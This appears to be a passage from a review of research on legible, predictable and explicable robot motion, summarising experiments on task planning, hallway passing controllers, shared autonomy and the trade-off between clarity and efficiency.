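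The simulated observers also differed in how much they noticed. In logistics without the cost penalty, the gain in legibility fell from 3.08 to 1.15 when the observer missed 80% of the actions and their details, but in intrusion detection it rose from 1.00 to 1.16. So a method that works well for one task and observer may not help with another.

### When the properties conflict

Chakraborti and colleagues sort explicability, predictability and legibility by what the person already knows. Explicability and predictability assume the person knows the robot's goal, while legibility applies when there are several possible goals.

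A plan can be explicable without being predictable. If two equally short corridors lead to the storeroom, the person would find either one reasonable but can't tell which the robot will take. Conversely, a plan that nobody would have expected as a whole can become predictable after its odd opening, as with the robot that planned for t = 2.

Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that explicability will matter less as people get used to a robot's quirks. Legibility and predictability should stay useful, because even someone who knows the robot perfectly may not know which goal it has today or which of two corridors it will choose.

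*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) combines all three properties in one calculation. Its observer considers several models of the robot, each with its own goal and abilities, plus an "unknown" model that gives every possible behavior the same small probability. The unknown model, which the observer in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula lacks, covers the chance that the robot has broken down or is doing something the person hasn't thought of.

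After the person has seen some of the robot's behavior, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each model. Explicability is the total probability of all the models except the unknown one. Legibility is the probability of the models that have the robot's true goal. Predictability is the probability the person gives to the way the robot actually continues. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) shows that this definition of explicability reduces to the older one based on distance when the person has only one known model in mind and expects a noisily rational robot. A plan then becomes less explicable as its extra cost grows.

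This example uses invented numbers to show what the unknown model changes. An office robot is fetching either coffee or mail. The person assigns a probability of 49.5% to each goal and 1% to the unknown model. The robot is actually fetching coffee.

| Route | Probability if coffee | Probability if mail | Probability if unknown | Belief in coffee without the unknown model | Belief in coffee with it |
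|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly direct | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 83% | 83% |
| Very wide detour | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 99% | 33% |

If coffee and mail are the only possibilities, the detour is the more legible route. Once the person can also conclude that something else is going on, the detour is neither legible nor explicable, and the unknown model has a probability of 67%.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this by showing people recruited through Mechanical Turk a robot's path on a map of an office. They told participants that the robot might be fetching coffee, fetching mail, or doing some other task, and added a plant and a trash bin to the map. One group saw a wide detour that made it impossible for the robot to reach the mail. Under the usual definition, this path should have made it clear that the robot was fetching coffee, but 27 of the 30 people whose answers counted said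 it was fetching neither. In the group that saw a more ordinary path to the coffee, 28 of 31 identified the goal.

The result doesn't show that people found the detour inexplicable. Each path headed toward an unrelated object, so some people may have concluded that the robot was going to the trash bin. The researchers asked this group to guess the goal, not to rate how surprising the path was.

Their two other experiments did measure surprise. In one, 22 people compared the same detour on two maps and rated it more surprising on the map with more alternative routes (8.2 versus 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, p = 0.04). The researchers excluded 12 others who didn't describe a straight line as the path they expected. In the other experiment, 32 people saw a path that fitted both goals and 31 saw one that fitted only the coffee goal. Average surprise was 2.2 in the first group and 1.9 in the second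 on a seven-point scale, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.4). This is compatible with the theory that explicability depends on whether a path fits any goal, not on how many it fits, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real difference.

A planner can use the unknown model to avoid excessive detours. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) lets the robot's reward depend on the observer's beliefs in any way the designer chooses. In a maze with two goals, a robot rewarded only for legibility made a detour away from the goal it wasn't heading for. Adding a penalty for looking random shortened the detour.

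Finding the best plan of this kind is PSPACE-complete in general, making it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. An exact method failed to solve some of the test problems within an hour and two gigabytes of memory. In all but one of the tests, a method that samples possible futures found better plans than one that ignored the observer. In the remaining test, ignoring the observer already gave the best plan. The observers were again simulated.

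Explicability also has a drawback that the calculation leaves out. A robot that always does what the person expects may confirm a false belief about how it works, which Sreedharan and colleagues compare to a white lie. They suggest a stricter rule under which the robot considers only its own optimal plans and picks the one closest to what the person expects. The storeroom example has only one optimal plan, so the robot would still leave through the yard.

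### How the evidence compares with that for motion

Studies with people gave more consistently favorable results for task plans than for motion, but the evidence is weaker. Participants labeled, rated or interpreted plans shown in videos, simulations, pictures or maps. They did not have to act on what they understood, so these studies have no measure equivalent to the coordination time in the tea experiment. The closest is the sensor-jamming study with 14 people, where the plans were routes between points and distance was a reasonable guide to what people expected.

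The explicability results may be consistent partly because the tests were easier. Motion researchers have compared rival methods on crowded tables, from different viewpoints and with different robots, and exaggerated motion sometimes failed. The explicability studies mostly compared a new planner with one that did not account for the observer, often on problems where the most efficient plan was bound to look strange. Only 13, 10 and 9 people judged the final plans in these studies, far fewer than took part in the largest motion studies.

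Even this kind of evidence is scarce for symbolic planners designed for legibility. Persiani and Hellström leave for future work the question of whether their measure of efficiency matches what people find legible.

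## What should a robot make clear to people walking past it?

A restaurant customer who sees a robot carrying food wants to know whether it is coming to their table. Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani designed the planner in *Legibot* for this situation. They showed 132 people videos of a simulated robot and asked which of two customers it was approaching. During the first half of the journey, people who saw the planner's legible paths answered correctly more often than people who saw an ordinary planner's paths. In the third quarter, they did no better.

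Someone walking toward a robot in a hallway can usually assume that it is going to the far end, but to decide whether to step left or right, they need to know which side it will pass on. They have only a few seconds to find out because both of them are moving.

The person's reaction also changes what the robot should do. A robot arm reaching for a cup has the same target however the observer reacts, but a robot that was going to pass on the left may have to switch sides if the person steps to the same side. The people in most legibility experiments had also agreed to watch the robot, but a pedestrian may be looking at a phone.

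### From destinations to passing sides

Much of the work on legible navigation follows earlier research on robot arms in trying to make the robot's destination clear. The planner in *Social Momentum* (2018) instead shows how the robot will avoid a collision. It predicts from people's movements how they are likely to avoid one another, and picks an action consistent with that prediction. In simulations, the resulting paths wound around each other less than those produced by common collision-avoidance methods. A user study suggested that observers find these simpler paths easier to interpret.

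*Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) describes a corridor robot that moves aside, away from an oncoming person, and then follows the wall. *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, 2023) extends the definitions of legible and predictable motion to interactions such as choosing which side to pass on.

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis directly compared the two kinds of intent. They had people walk past the same robot while it ran five controllers, the programs that control how it moves from moment to moment.

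### Five controllers for one robot

All five controllers use model predictive control, which means the robot keeps making short plans and revising them. Twenty times a second, the software samples 250 possible movements for the next three seconds and scores them for safety and progress. It assumes the person will keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. The controllers differ only in what they add to the score to make the robot's intent clear.

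The destination-based controller uses a version of the goal-probability formula to reward movements that show which end of the hallway the robot is going to. Driving straight ahead shows this most clearly, so the controller gives no extra reward for moving to either side.

The fixed-side controller uses the same formula, but its candidate goals are two invented points, one to the left and one to the right of the hallway's end. The researchers assigned the robot one of these points at random before the trial, and it steered toward that side for the whole encounter, even if the person was heading there too.

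The adaptive-side controller has the same two points but chooses between them while the robot moves. It applies the formula to the person's path to estimate which side they prefer and steers the robot toward the other side.

Social Momentum also adapts to the person, but instead of the invented points, it uses the motion of the robot and person as a pair. The fifth controller has no legibility term, so the robot only makes progress and avoids collisions.

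### How angular momentum encodes a passing side

Two people who walk past each other turn around the point midway between them, a little like dancers who link arms. If each keeps to their own right, the pair turns counterclockwise when seen from above. If each keeps left, it turns clockwise. Angular momentum measures this turning, and its sign gives the direction. If the robot and the person count as equal masses of one unit, the formula is:

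L = ½ (r_x v_y − r_y v_x)

Here r and v are the robot's position and velocity relative to the person, x runs across the hallway, and y runs along it.

Suppose the robot drives up the hallway at 0.33 meters per second and the person walks down it at 1.11, so they approach each other at 1.44. If the robot is half a meter to the right of the person's line, L is ½ × 0.5 × 1.44, or 0.36. If the robot is half a meter to the left, L is −0.36. If they are heading straight for each other, L is zero and neither side has an advantage.

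The robot can also change L by turning. If it is directly in front of the person, 4 meters away, and drifts to its right at 0.1 meters per second, L rises from zero to 0.2. The same drift from 1 meter away would raise L only to 0.05. A planner that rewards a large L therefore favors turning early. In the hallway, Social Momentum made the earliest and widest sideways movements of the five controllers.

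Social Momentum rewards movements that make L larger in magnitude without changing its sign. If the person drifts to their own right, L becomes positive and the robot moves to its right too, which makes it clearer to both of them which side they will pass on.

When a robot and a person approach each other and neither has started to turn, the robot has no emerging choice of side to reinforce. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) describes one way to break this deadlock by giving the robot a bias toward one side. In head-on trials, the robot at first followed its bias but quickly switched if the person went the other way.

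### What 45 people did and what they thought

Goyal and colleagues used room dividers to build a hallway 2 meters wide and 5.8 meters long. The 45 participants came from a university and were 22 years old on average. They acted as factory inspectors, walking back and forth to place a colored sticker on a pad at each end, while the robot drove the opposite way. A gong signaled when to set off, so that they met the robot head-on each time. Each participant placed six stickers with each of the robot's controllers, and the order of the controllers varied between participants.

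The researchers used the recorded paths to calculate how close the centers of the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They considered the conflict resolved once this predicted distance reached 0.8 meters and stayed at least that large until the two passed each other. The table shows how long before the closest approach this happened and how much of the avoiding the robot did. It also gives people's ratings of the robot's competence and their own discomfort, both on nine-point scales.

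| Controller | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of avoiding | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination-based | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

At the example's walking speed, the average among these participants, 1.63 seconds corresponds to a distance of about 2.3 meters along the hallway. With no legibility, the distance was about 0.4 meters. With the destination-based controller, it was about 0.1 meters, so the person and the robot were practically side by side before they had a comfortable gap.

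People also walked more smoothly when the robot made its passing side clear. Their average acceleration, which rises when they speed up, slow down or swerve, was significantly lower with each of the three passing-side controllers than with either of the other two. It was highest with the destination-based controller. One participant complained that this robot "took the same path I was moving".

People rated the robot as significantly more competent with Social Momentum and the adaptive-side controller than with the other three. They also found the adaptive-side robot less mentally demanding to walk past than the destination-based and non-legible ones. Discomfort ratings differed less, and Social Momentum's were not significantly better than any other controller's.

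The study's most direct questionnaire item on legibility asked whether people could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go, and the answers did not differ significantly between controllers. The wording may explain this, because "where" suggests a destination and everyone could see that the robot was going to the other end. Even so, the study provides no direct evidence that people inferred the passing side sooner.

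Goyal and colleagues analyzed the conflict-resolution time and how much of the avoiding the robot did only after this question had shown no difference. They interpret an earlier resolution as a sign that people recognized the robot's intent earlier. However, predicted clearance depends on both paths, so it can reach 0.8 meters because the robot moved out of the way, whether or not the person understood its intent.

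The measure's design also favors Social Momentum. The predicted clearance is the size of r_x v_y − r_y v_x divided by the speed at which the two are moving relative to each other. Apart from a factor of one half, the numerator is the angular momentum that the controller tries to increase, so Social Momentum's 1.63 seconds partly confirms that the controller works as designed. The acceleration and competence results are better evidence that it helped people, since the formula contains neither. Mavrogiannis also helped develop Social Momentum, and the team tuned each controller separately, so an independent comparison would be useful.

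### Clear, polite or just out of the way

A robot that moves aside early shows where it will pass and leaves the person more room. Either effect could explain why people walked more smoothly.

The measure of who did the avoiding comes from *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025). At each moment, the method compares the predicted conflict with what it would have been if the robot had kept its previous speed and direction. Any reduction counts toward the robot's share of the avoiding. In simulated head-on meetings, two equally responsive agents each had a share of 50%, while an agent that gave way alone had a share of 100%.

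In the hallway, people gave the highest competence ratings to the controllers with which the robot did the most avoiding. They may have liked those robots because they gave way, not because they were easy to interpret. Even with Social Momentum, though, the robot did less than a quarter of the avoiding. Probst and colleagues cite studies in which people compensated for robots' poor navigation in public places, and suggest that this could become a nuisance as such robots become more common.

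Doing a low share of the avoiding isn't always a fault. When a robot overtakes someone from behind, that person does none of it, and nobody would expect them to. When the two meet head-on and can see each other coming, it is more reasonable to expect the robot to do its share.

Politeness also includes keeping to the conventional side. Across all the controllers, the person and robot passed on that side in 69% of encounters, far more than chance would produce. When a robot doesn't signal a side, the person chooses, and people tend to follow the convention. The share was therefore highest with the destination-based controller (81%) and the controller with no legibility (76%). If encounters went smoothly because people followed the convention, these two controllers should have done best.

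The fixed-side controller chose its side at random, which helps to separate the effect of clarity from that of courtesy. Only 51% of its encounters followed the convention, and the robot did not account for where the person was going. People still walked more smoothly with it than with no legibility, and the conflict was resolved almost a second earlier. Showing a side early seems to help even when that side is neither the usual one nor the one the person would have chosen.

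However, it did not improve people's opinion of the robot. The fixed-side and non-legible robots both scored 5.05 for competence, and one participant said the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". Ratings improved only when the robot both showed a side and took account of the person's movements.

The separation is only partial, because even a robot that picks its side at random moves out of the middle of a narrow hallway. The fixed-side robot did slightly more of the avoiding than the non-legible one, 18% compared with 14%. To isolate clarity, researchers could compare robots that leave the same amount of room but start turning at different times.

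In an online study, *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues asked 166 people to rank four videos of a four-legged robot meeting a person in a hallway 1.5 meters wide. In one video, the robot kept to the right, moved slowly and pointed its arm where it was about to go. In each of the other three, it left out one of these behaviors. The robot that did not keep right ranked last, below the one that did not point. This result seems at first to contradict the finding about convention.

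But Ikeda and colleagues compared keeping right with the robot's standard behavior of walking down the middle, so their result doesn't separate the effect of following the convention from the effect of getting out of the way. Viewers also rated the robot's intended path as less clear when it pointed but did not keep right than when it used all three behaviors. A robot's position in a hallway seems to be a signal in itself, although leaving out the gesture lowered these ratings even more. The viewers were also judging somebody else's encounter with the robot.

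### Walking past the robot while distracted

The formula behind the first three controllers allows for inattention through a number, λ (lambda), which is the inverse of the rationality coefficient β. When λ is large, the model's pedestrian draws only vague conclusions from the robot's motion. This treats a distracted person as seeing all of the robot's motion unclearly, but someone reading a phone may miss two seconds completely and then see the robot clearly. The controllers also don't estimate λ during an encounter; Goyal and colleagues leave that for future work.

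In the second study, another 45 people did the same sticker task while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. Each person met the robot with three of the controllers: Social Momentum, adaptive side and no legibility. The people from the first study were the undistracted comparison group.

With the extra task, people rated the mental demand at 8.58 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.14 in the first study, and their average walking speed fell from 1.11 to 0.96 meters per second. The task can't have been overwhelming, since 91% of them answered every question correctly.

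Social Momentum led to smoother walking than no legibility (p < 0.05). The adaptive-side controller also did better on average than no legibility, but the difference was not statistically significant. Conflicts ended 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 seconds with no legibility. The robot did 24%, 23% and 20% of the avoiding, respectively.

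People's ratings no longer distinguished the controllers. Their scores for competence and discomfort varied less than in the first study, perhaps because they had paid too little attention to the robot to form a detailed opinion. They also had less to compare the robots with, because they hadn't encountered the destination-based robot, which people in the first study rated worst. If inattention was the reason, a company that relied on customer surveys could miss an improvement in how people move around its robots.

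The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence that it helped them either more or less. With 45 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In an exploratory analysis of the distracted group, Social Momentum's advantage in smoothness was about twice as large for fast walkers as for slow ones. The overall test for an effect of walking speed was not significant, so another experiment would need to check whether this difference is real.

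The conflict-resolution times are also odd, because with all three controllers the predicted gap opened earlier for distracted people than for attentive ones. If the measure tracked how soon people recognized the robot's intent, the gap should have opened later for distracted people. Slower walking explains only part of the difference. With Social Momentum, the distracted people were still about 3 meters from the robot when the conflict ended, compared with 2.3 meters in the first study. They may have kept to one side as a precaution, which again suggests that the measure reflects more than how well people read the robot's motion.

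These people were distracted, but they knew that the robot would come toward them after every gong. In the trials in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, the robot came closest to the person when the person was unaware of it. Someone who hasn't noticed a robot can't interpret its path or help avoid a collision, so the robot has to avoid the person on its own.

### A slow robot

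The robot in both hallway studies never went faster than 0.33 meters per second, the manufacturer's recommended limit and less than a third of the participants' average walking speed. People had time to watch it and could walk around it without much risk. The low speed also restricted how far the robot could move aside, which may be one reason it did so little of the avoiding.

A faster robot would have to make clear from further away which side it will pass on. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), operators drove a robot toward pedestrians in a hallway at 1.4 and 2.8 meters per second. If a person walks toward such a robot at 1.11 meters per second, settling the passing side 1.63 seconds before they meet means settling it when they are about 4 meters apart at the lower robot speed. At the higher speed, the distance is 6.4 meters, which is longer than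 the whole hallway that Goyal and colleagues built.

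## How much efficiency is clarity worth?

A detour that makes a robot's goal clear takes extra time and energy and is sometimes less safe. But people may wait less, guess wrong less often and walk more smoothly. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on the task, and on who it burdens and who it helps.

### Who pays and who benefits

The robot's owner pays for the extra energy. If the robot is already moving as fast as it can, the owner also loses time, as does anyone waiting for what the robot is bringing. The tea experiment did not account for this delay, because all its paths took the same amount of time.

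Planning can add a delay before the robot moves. Dragan and colleagues report that, with the squared-speed cost, legible motion takes no longer to plan than predictable motion. Other formulas are harder to work with. *Fast Anticipatory Motion Planning for Close-Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) explains that an earlier planner's legibility formula tied the points of a path together, so the planner could not improve each point separately. The paper's formula avoids this by using the starting position, current position and time to estimate the cost so far.

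Clear motion mainly helps people who have to coordinate with the robot. In a study by Goyal and colleagues, pedestrians walked more smoothly when the robot showed which side it would pass on. A bystander who already knows the robot's goal gains nothing, and has to put up with a robot that takes up more room and moves less predictably.

### When a slower robot makes a faster team

A simple rule shows when a detour shortens a shared task. Suppose the robot and the person each do one part, the person can start once they have inferred the robot's goal, and the task is complete when both have finished. Then:

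team time = the larger of R and (c + H)

R is how long the robot's part takes, c is the coordination time, and H is how long the person then works. A legible path adds d seconds to R and takes s seconds off c. It makes the team faster if s is greater than zero and

d < (c + H) − R

The right-hand side is how long the robot would otherwise have waited for the person. The team saves s or what is left of that wait after the detour, whichever is smaller.

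In an example with invented numbers, a robot takes 8 seconds to fetch a cup by the direct path. The person working with it can tell which cup it is going for after 5 seconds and then needs 6 more to collect the ingredients, so the order takes 11 seconds. The legible path takes the robot 9 seconds, but the person can tell which cup it is going for after 3.5 seconds and finishes at 9.5. The order is done 1.5 seconds sooner, even though the robot takes 1 second longer.

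If the person needed only 2 seconds to collect the ingredients, the same detour would increase the team's time from 8 seconds to 9, because the robot would finish last either way. Clearer motion can also save time by preventing wrong guesses. If a wrong guess delays the person by 4 seconds and the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the team in the first example saves another 0.6 seconds on average. The rule assumes that people work equally fast after an early guess, but some participants in the tea experiment lost time by looking back to check.

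A robot can also learn by trial and error how much of a detour is worthwhile, if its reward depends on how quickly the team finishes. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017), a humanoid robot reached for colored buttons. Each of the thirty participants pressed a button of the same color as soon as they felt sure which one the robot would press. The reward included no measure of legibility, yet the robot's motion became more legible, and motion learned with one person was also more legible to others.

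An earlier paper from the same group, *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions* (2015), reports two experiments in which this kind of learning made the whole task faster, which the tea experiment did not establish. But if the person's task in those experiments was similar to pressing a button, which takes almost no time, most of the job was working out the goal. A 2026 study of assisted steering, described below, found that clearer motion made the task take longer.

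### Why a planner for legibility doesn't stop by itself

With the squared-speed cost, a planner that maximizes only legibility keeps moving the path further out, even when doing so adds very little legibility. The table applies Dragan and Srinivasa's formula to the two-goal layout used earlier, for a movement that lasts one unit of time and is halfway up at the midpoint.

| Distance right of center at the midpoint | Cost of the path | Probability of the true goal at the midpoint |
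|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (direct path) | 8.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 9 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 13 | 99.97% |
| 3 | 21 | 99.9994% |

The first step outward raises the probability a lot relative to the path cost it adds. The last step raises the cost by more than 60% and the probability by about 0.03 percentage points, but the planner still takes it because the score doesn't include path cost.

The percentages are also unrealistic, because the formula doesn't allow for people deciding that the robot has broken down or is doing something else. The formula is least reliable for the kinds of motion the planner moves toward.

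### The trust region

Dragan and Srinivasa's solution is to use the legibility formula only for paths that are still fairly predictable. They score a path's predictability as exp(−C(ξ)), where C(ξ) is its cost. If a path must have a predictability of at least p, then exp(−C(ξ)) ≥ p. Taking logarithms turns this into C(ξ) ≤ −ln p. Calling the right-hand side β gives the trust region:

C(ξ) ≤ β

This β limits cost and is unrelated to the rationality coefficient, which is also written β. In the layout above, a β of 9 would stop the path 1 unit to the right of center, and a β of 13 would stop it 2 units to the right.

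While the cost is below β, the planner improves the path as before. At the limit, it changes the step to:

new path = old path + (1/η) M⁻¹ (∇Legibility − w ∇C)

The planner sets the weight w just high enough to keep the path's cost C at the limit. Subtracting w ∇C removes the part of the step that would raise C. The path can still become clearer by changing shape, for example by bending earlier, but only if its cost stays the same.

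### How large a detour helped people

In their 2014 article, Dragan and Srinivasa tested the trust region online and got usable answers from 297 people. They generated seven paths for a moving dot with two possible goals. One was the direct path, and the others had β set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each person watched one path in a slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they thought they knew the goal. As in the earlier video study, faster correct guesses earned higher scores.

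Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then stopped improving. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct path (p < 0.001). The value of β accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, compared with 2% for the type of path in the earlier study. Each β tested was double the one before, so the best value could be anywhere between 20 and 80. The best value also depends on the scene and the cost function, so a designer can't reuse it elsewhere.

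The researchers expected very large detours to lower the score, but found no significant drop between 40 and 320. Their test could rule out only a drop of 2.81 points or more, nearly three times the average difference between legible and predictable paths in the earlier study. With the largest detours, people also tended to stop the video very early or wait until the end, so we can learn little from their scores about how they interpreted the middle.

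In a follow-up, 90 people therefore watched the whole first half of either the direct path, the path with a β of 40 or the path with a β of 320. They guessed the goal and rated both their confidence and how strongly they believed that the dot was going to neither object. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was highest for the path with a β of 40 (p = 0.03 across the three groups). People who saw the path with a β of 320 believed much more strongly that the dot was going to neither object than those who saw the path with a β of 40 (p < 0.001). The question may have suggested this possibility, but both groups answered the same question.

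The later office-robot experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues, in which the robot took a wide detour away from the mail, is consistent with this finding. Together, the two experiments support some limit on detours, though neither tested a limit with a physical robot. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning β from each user or setting it according to how ambiguous the direct path is. They also suspect that human motion needs a tighter limit.

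### The risk near obstacles

A limit on a path's total cost does not make every part of the path safe. Passing close to an obstacle adds to the cost of the path so far, but that cost cancels out when the formula compares goals. This is why Dragan and Srinivasa's legible path went so near an obstacle even though their cost function penalized closeness.

A trust region limits this but doesn't prevent it, since the planner could use most of the allowance at one dangerous point. A designer therefore needs to set a separate minimum distance that applies however much clarity the robot would gain by going closer.

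When the obstacle is the other object the robot might be reaching for, moving away from it makes the robot's motion both clearer and safer. Two of the five people who described how they thought HERB would move expected it to reach from the side because of the other object. One thought its large hand would otherwise knock that object over.

The obstacle may also be the person. Jain, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization*, simulated an arm working near a person and measured how much of the time it stayed more than 20 centimeters away. Compared with ordinary motion, motion planned only for legibility raised that share from 83% to 91% when the person stood still and from 75% to 90% when both reached for distant objects, but lowered it from 52% to 48% when they reached for objects close together.

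The last difference is small compared with the variation between trials, and each situation included only five human movements. The difference gives no reason to rely on legible motion for safety in a crowded space, though it doesn't show that legible motion is more dangerous there. The researchers' own planner, CoMOTO, which also considered distance from the person, reached 62% in that situation.

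### Showing people what the robot thinks they want

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while software infers the person's goal and helps them reach it. The robot's motion can show the software's guess about that goal, since the robot has no goal of its own to reveal. The person can then let go of the controls if the guess is right, or correct it if it is wrong.

The June 2026 study *Legible Shared Autonomy* first tested this in a simulation with 20 people. They used a game controller to steer a dot toward one of two goals that were about 36 pixels apart and 550 pixels away, so a direct path looked nearly the same for both. The software chose each movement based on its progress toward the inferred goal plus its legibility, with legibility multiplied by a weight of 0, 5 or 10. Each person did five trials per weight. Halfway through each trial, the simulation paused and participants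 said whether they thought the robot had understood them and which goal they thought it had inferred. They later rated the robot's behavior on scales from 1 to 10.

| Legibility weight | Identified the robot's guess | Thought it had understood them | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 38% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 (medium) | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 (high) | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

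Without legibility, people identified the robot's guess barely more often than by chance. Medium legibility nearly eliminated this problem, so high legibility could add little. People found the high setting more intuitive on average, but their collaboration ratings leveled off at medium, and some called the robot too assertive.

The identification scores may partly reflect people's assumption that the robot had understood them. They knew which goal they wanted, so with that assumption they could name the robot's guess correctly without reading its motion. Clearer motion may have encouraged the assumption, or let people correct a wrong guess before the pause.

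In the test on a real arm, the 15 participants pushed the controls 27% less on average with legible assistance, and their collaboration ratings rose from 5.28 to 8.17. But the task took 12% longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91), and the reported test statistic implies that no participant was faster with legible assistance. If the researchers averaged effort over each trial, as they did in the simulation, total effort fell less, by about 18%, because the trials were longer.

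Here the person who gives up time is also the one who benefits. The system is meant for people with motor impairments, many of whom might gladly spend an extra second to steer less, though someone with a full tray of parts to sort might not. The researchers did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, and they warn that clear, forceful help toward the wrong object could be harder to override.

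### Weights or limits

*Legible Shared Autonomy* and CoMOTO both use a weighted sum of clarity and efficiency, and the weights determine how much efficiency the robot will give up for clarity. A hard cap such as the trust region instead maximizes clarity within a fixed limit on lost efficiency. The two methods are closely related, because w acts as a weight once a path reaches the limit.

The weighted sum and the cap behave differently when the scene changes. A weighted sum fixes how much extra distance the robot will travel for a given gain in clarity, so the robot goes almost straight when there is little to gain. A cap fixes only the maximum detour, so the robot may use all of it for a negligible improvement, like the step from 98.2% to 99.97% in the table above.

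Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, object that weights don't limit how much a robot gives up for other people. They mention robots that back away unexpectedly, or yield so much that they never finish the task. The objection is only partly right for legibility, because a score based on probability can't exceed 1, so a weighted sum limits the detour indirectly. If the direct path scores 0.6 and each unit of cost subtracts 0.1, the detour can add at most 4 units of cost. But the designer has to work out that limit, and it changes with the scene.

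The score in *Legible Shared Autonomy* is the logarithm of a probability ratio, which has no fixed maximum. The planner combines a weighted sum with a hard limit, considering only directions within a cone around the direct one.

Geldenbott and Leung's own planner, for robots that move among pedestrians, has an "inconvenience budget". It compares the planned path with the one the robot would take if nobody were there:

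(cost of the path − cost of the ideal path) / cost of the ideal path ≤ 0.2

The allowance therefore grows with the length of the trip, whereas a fixed β that suits a short reach might rule out even the direct path for a long one. To make the robot turn early, the planner also penalizes each step 5% more than the one before. Over its horizon of 25 steps, the penalty for a turn at the end is about 3.4 times the penalty for the same turn now.

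In simulated head-on meetings, this planner shared the work of avoiding a collision more evenly than methods that reacted late or froze. But the budget protects only the robot, so if moving aside within it doesn't leave enough room, the person has to provide the rest. The planner also enforces the budget strictly, while it treats collision avoidance as a penalty that other terms can outweigh. The simulated robot kept the required 1-meter distance, but a robot among real pedestrians would need the stricter rule to apply to safety.

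### When clarity is free and when it is useless

A robot can be clear without losing efficiency when its most efficient path already reveals its goal, as when it reaches for one of several well-separated cups or heads to a destination in a corridor. Showing which side it will pass on does reduce efficiency, because the robot has to move aside.

A planner that exaggerates its motions everywhere wastes effort when the goal is already clear. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues tested this with a simulated mobile robot and two well-separated goals. They measured efficiency on a scale where 0 matches the least efficient training example and 1 matches the most efficient. Their system, which exaggerates only in ambiguous scenes, scored 0.85. An ordinary diffusion model scored 0.61, and their reconstruction of the always-legible method scored −0.07, worse than any of the training examples.

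Clarity has no benefit when the person already knows what the robot will do. Dragan and colleagues suggest that functional motion may be enough for repetitive factory work, or for tasks in which everyone has a separate, agreed role. They recommend predictable motion when people work close to the robot and surprises would bother them.

*Understanding Entrainment in Human Groups* (2024) studied people doing a repetitive task together that took about 2.3 seconds per repetition. It recommends that robots keep their movements consistent from one repetition to the next, which reduces the need for legible motion, and adapt to their partner only over longer periods. This recommendation is based on people working with each other and still needs to be tested with robots. Consistency also stops helping when the robot has to do something out of sequence.

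## What happens when the robot is wrong about its observer?

To plan legible motion, a robot has to make assumptions about which movements the person watching considers efficient, which goals they think it might have, what they can see and how closely they are paying attention. If an assumption is wrong, the robot may take a detour that doesn't help the person infer its goal or leads them to infer the wrong one, and then carry on as if they had understood.

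### How each error misleads people

In the earlier worked example, the robot starts at (0, 0), its target cup is at (1, 4) and another cup is at (−1, 4). Swinging right through (1.5, 2) raises the target cup's calculated probability at the halfway point from 61% to 76%. In each invented case below, the person differs from the robot's observer model in one way.

If the robot is wrong about the cost function a person expects it to follow, its motion can suggest the wrong goal. Suppose the left-hand cup has its handle on the right, and the person expects the arm to curve round to it through (1.5, 2). If the arm swings through that point on its way to the right-hand cup, it matches the path they expect for the left-hand one. For them, the extra length is zero for the left-hand cup and 0.44 for the right-hand cup, so they give the true goal a probability of only 39%.

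The person may also consider a goal that the robot has left out. Suppose there is a third cup at (3, 4), which the robot ignores because it is dirty. The point (1.5, 2) is halfway along the direct path to that cup. The person now gives the third cup a probability of 54% and the true cup 35%. If the robot had reached directly for the true cup, the person would have given it 41% and the third cup 32%.

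A person's view of the motion depends on where they are. Someone sitting at the right-hand end of the table sees the two cups one behind the other, and the swing mostly brings the hand closer to them. If they can't judge depth at all, they will still give each cup a 50% chance of being the target, however far the arm swings.

Attention matters because the hand has to come back after it swings out. Suppose the person sees the hand only between the halfway and three-quarter points, when it is moving left again. From that part alone, they would give the true cup a 57% probability, while the robot assumes they have reached 81%. If they saw the same part of a direct reach, they would give it 63%, so the detour makes the goal harder to recognize for someone who looks up late. The attention parameter in the hallway controllers does not cover this case.

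### Five people, five expectations

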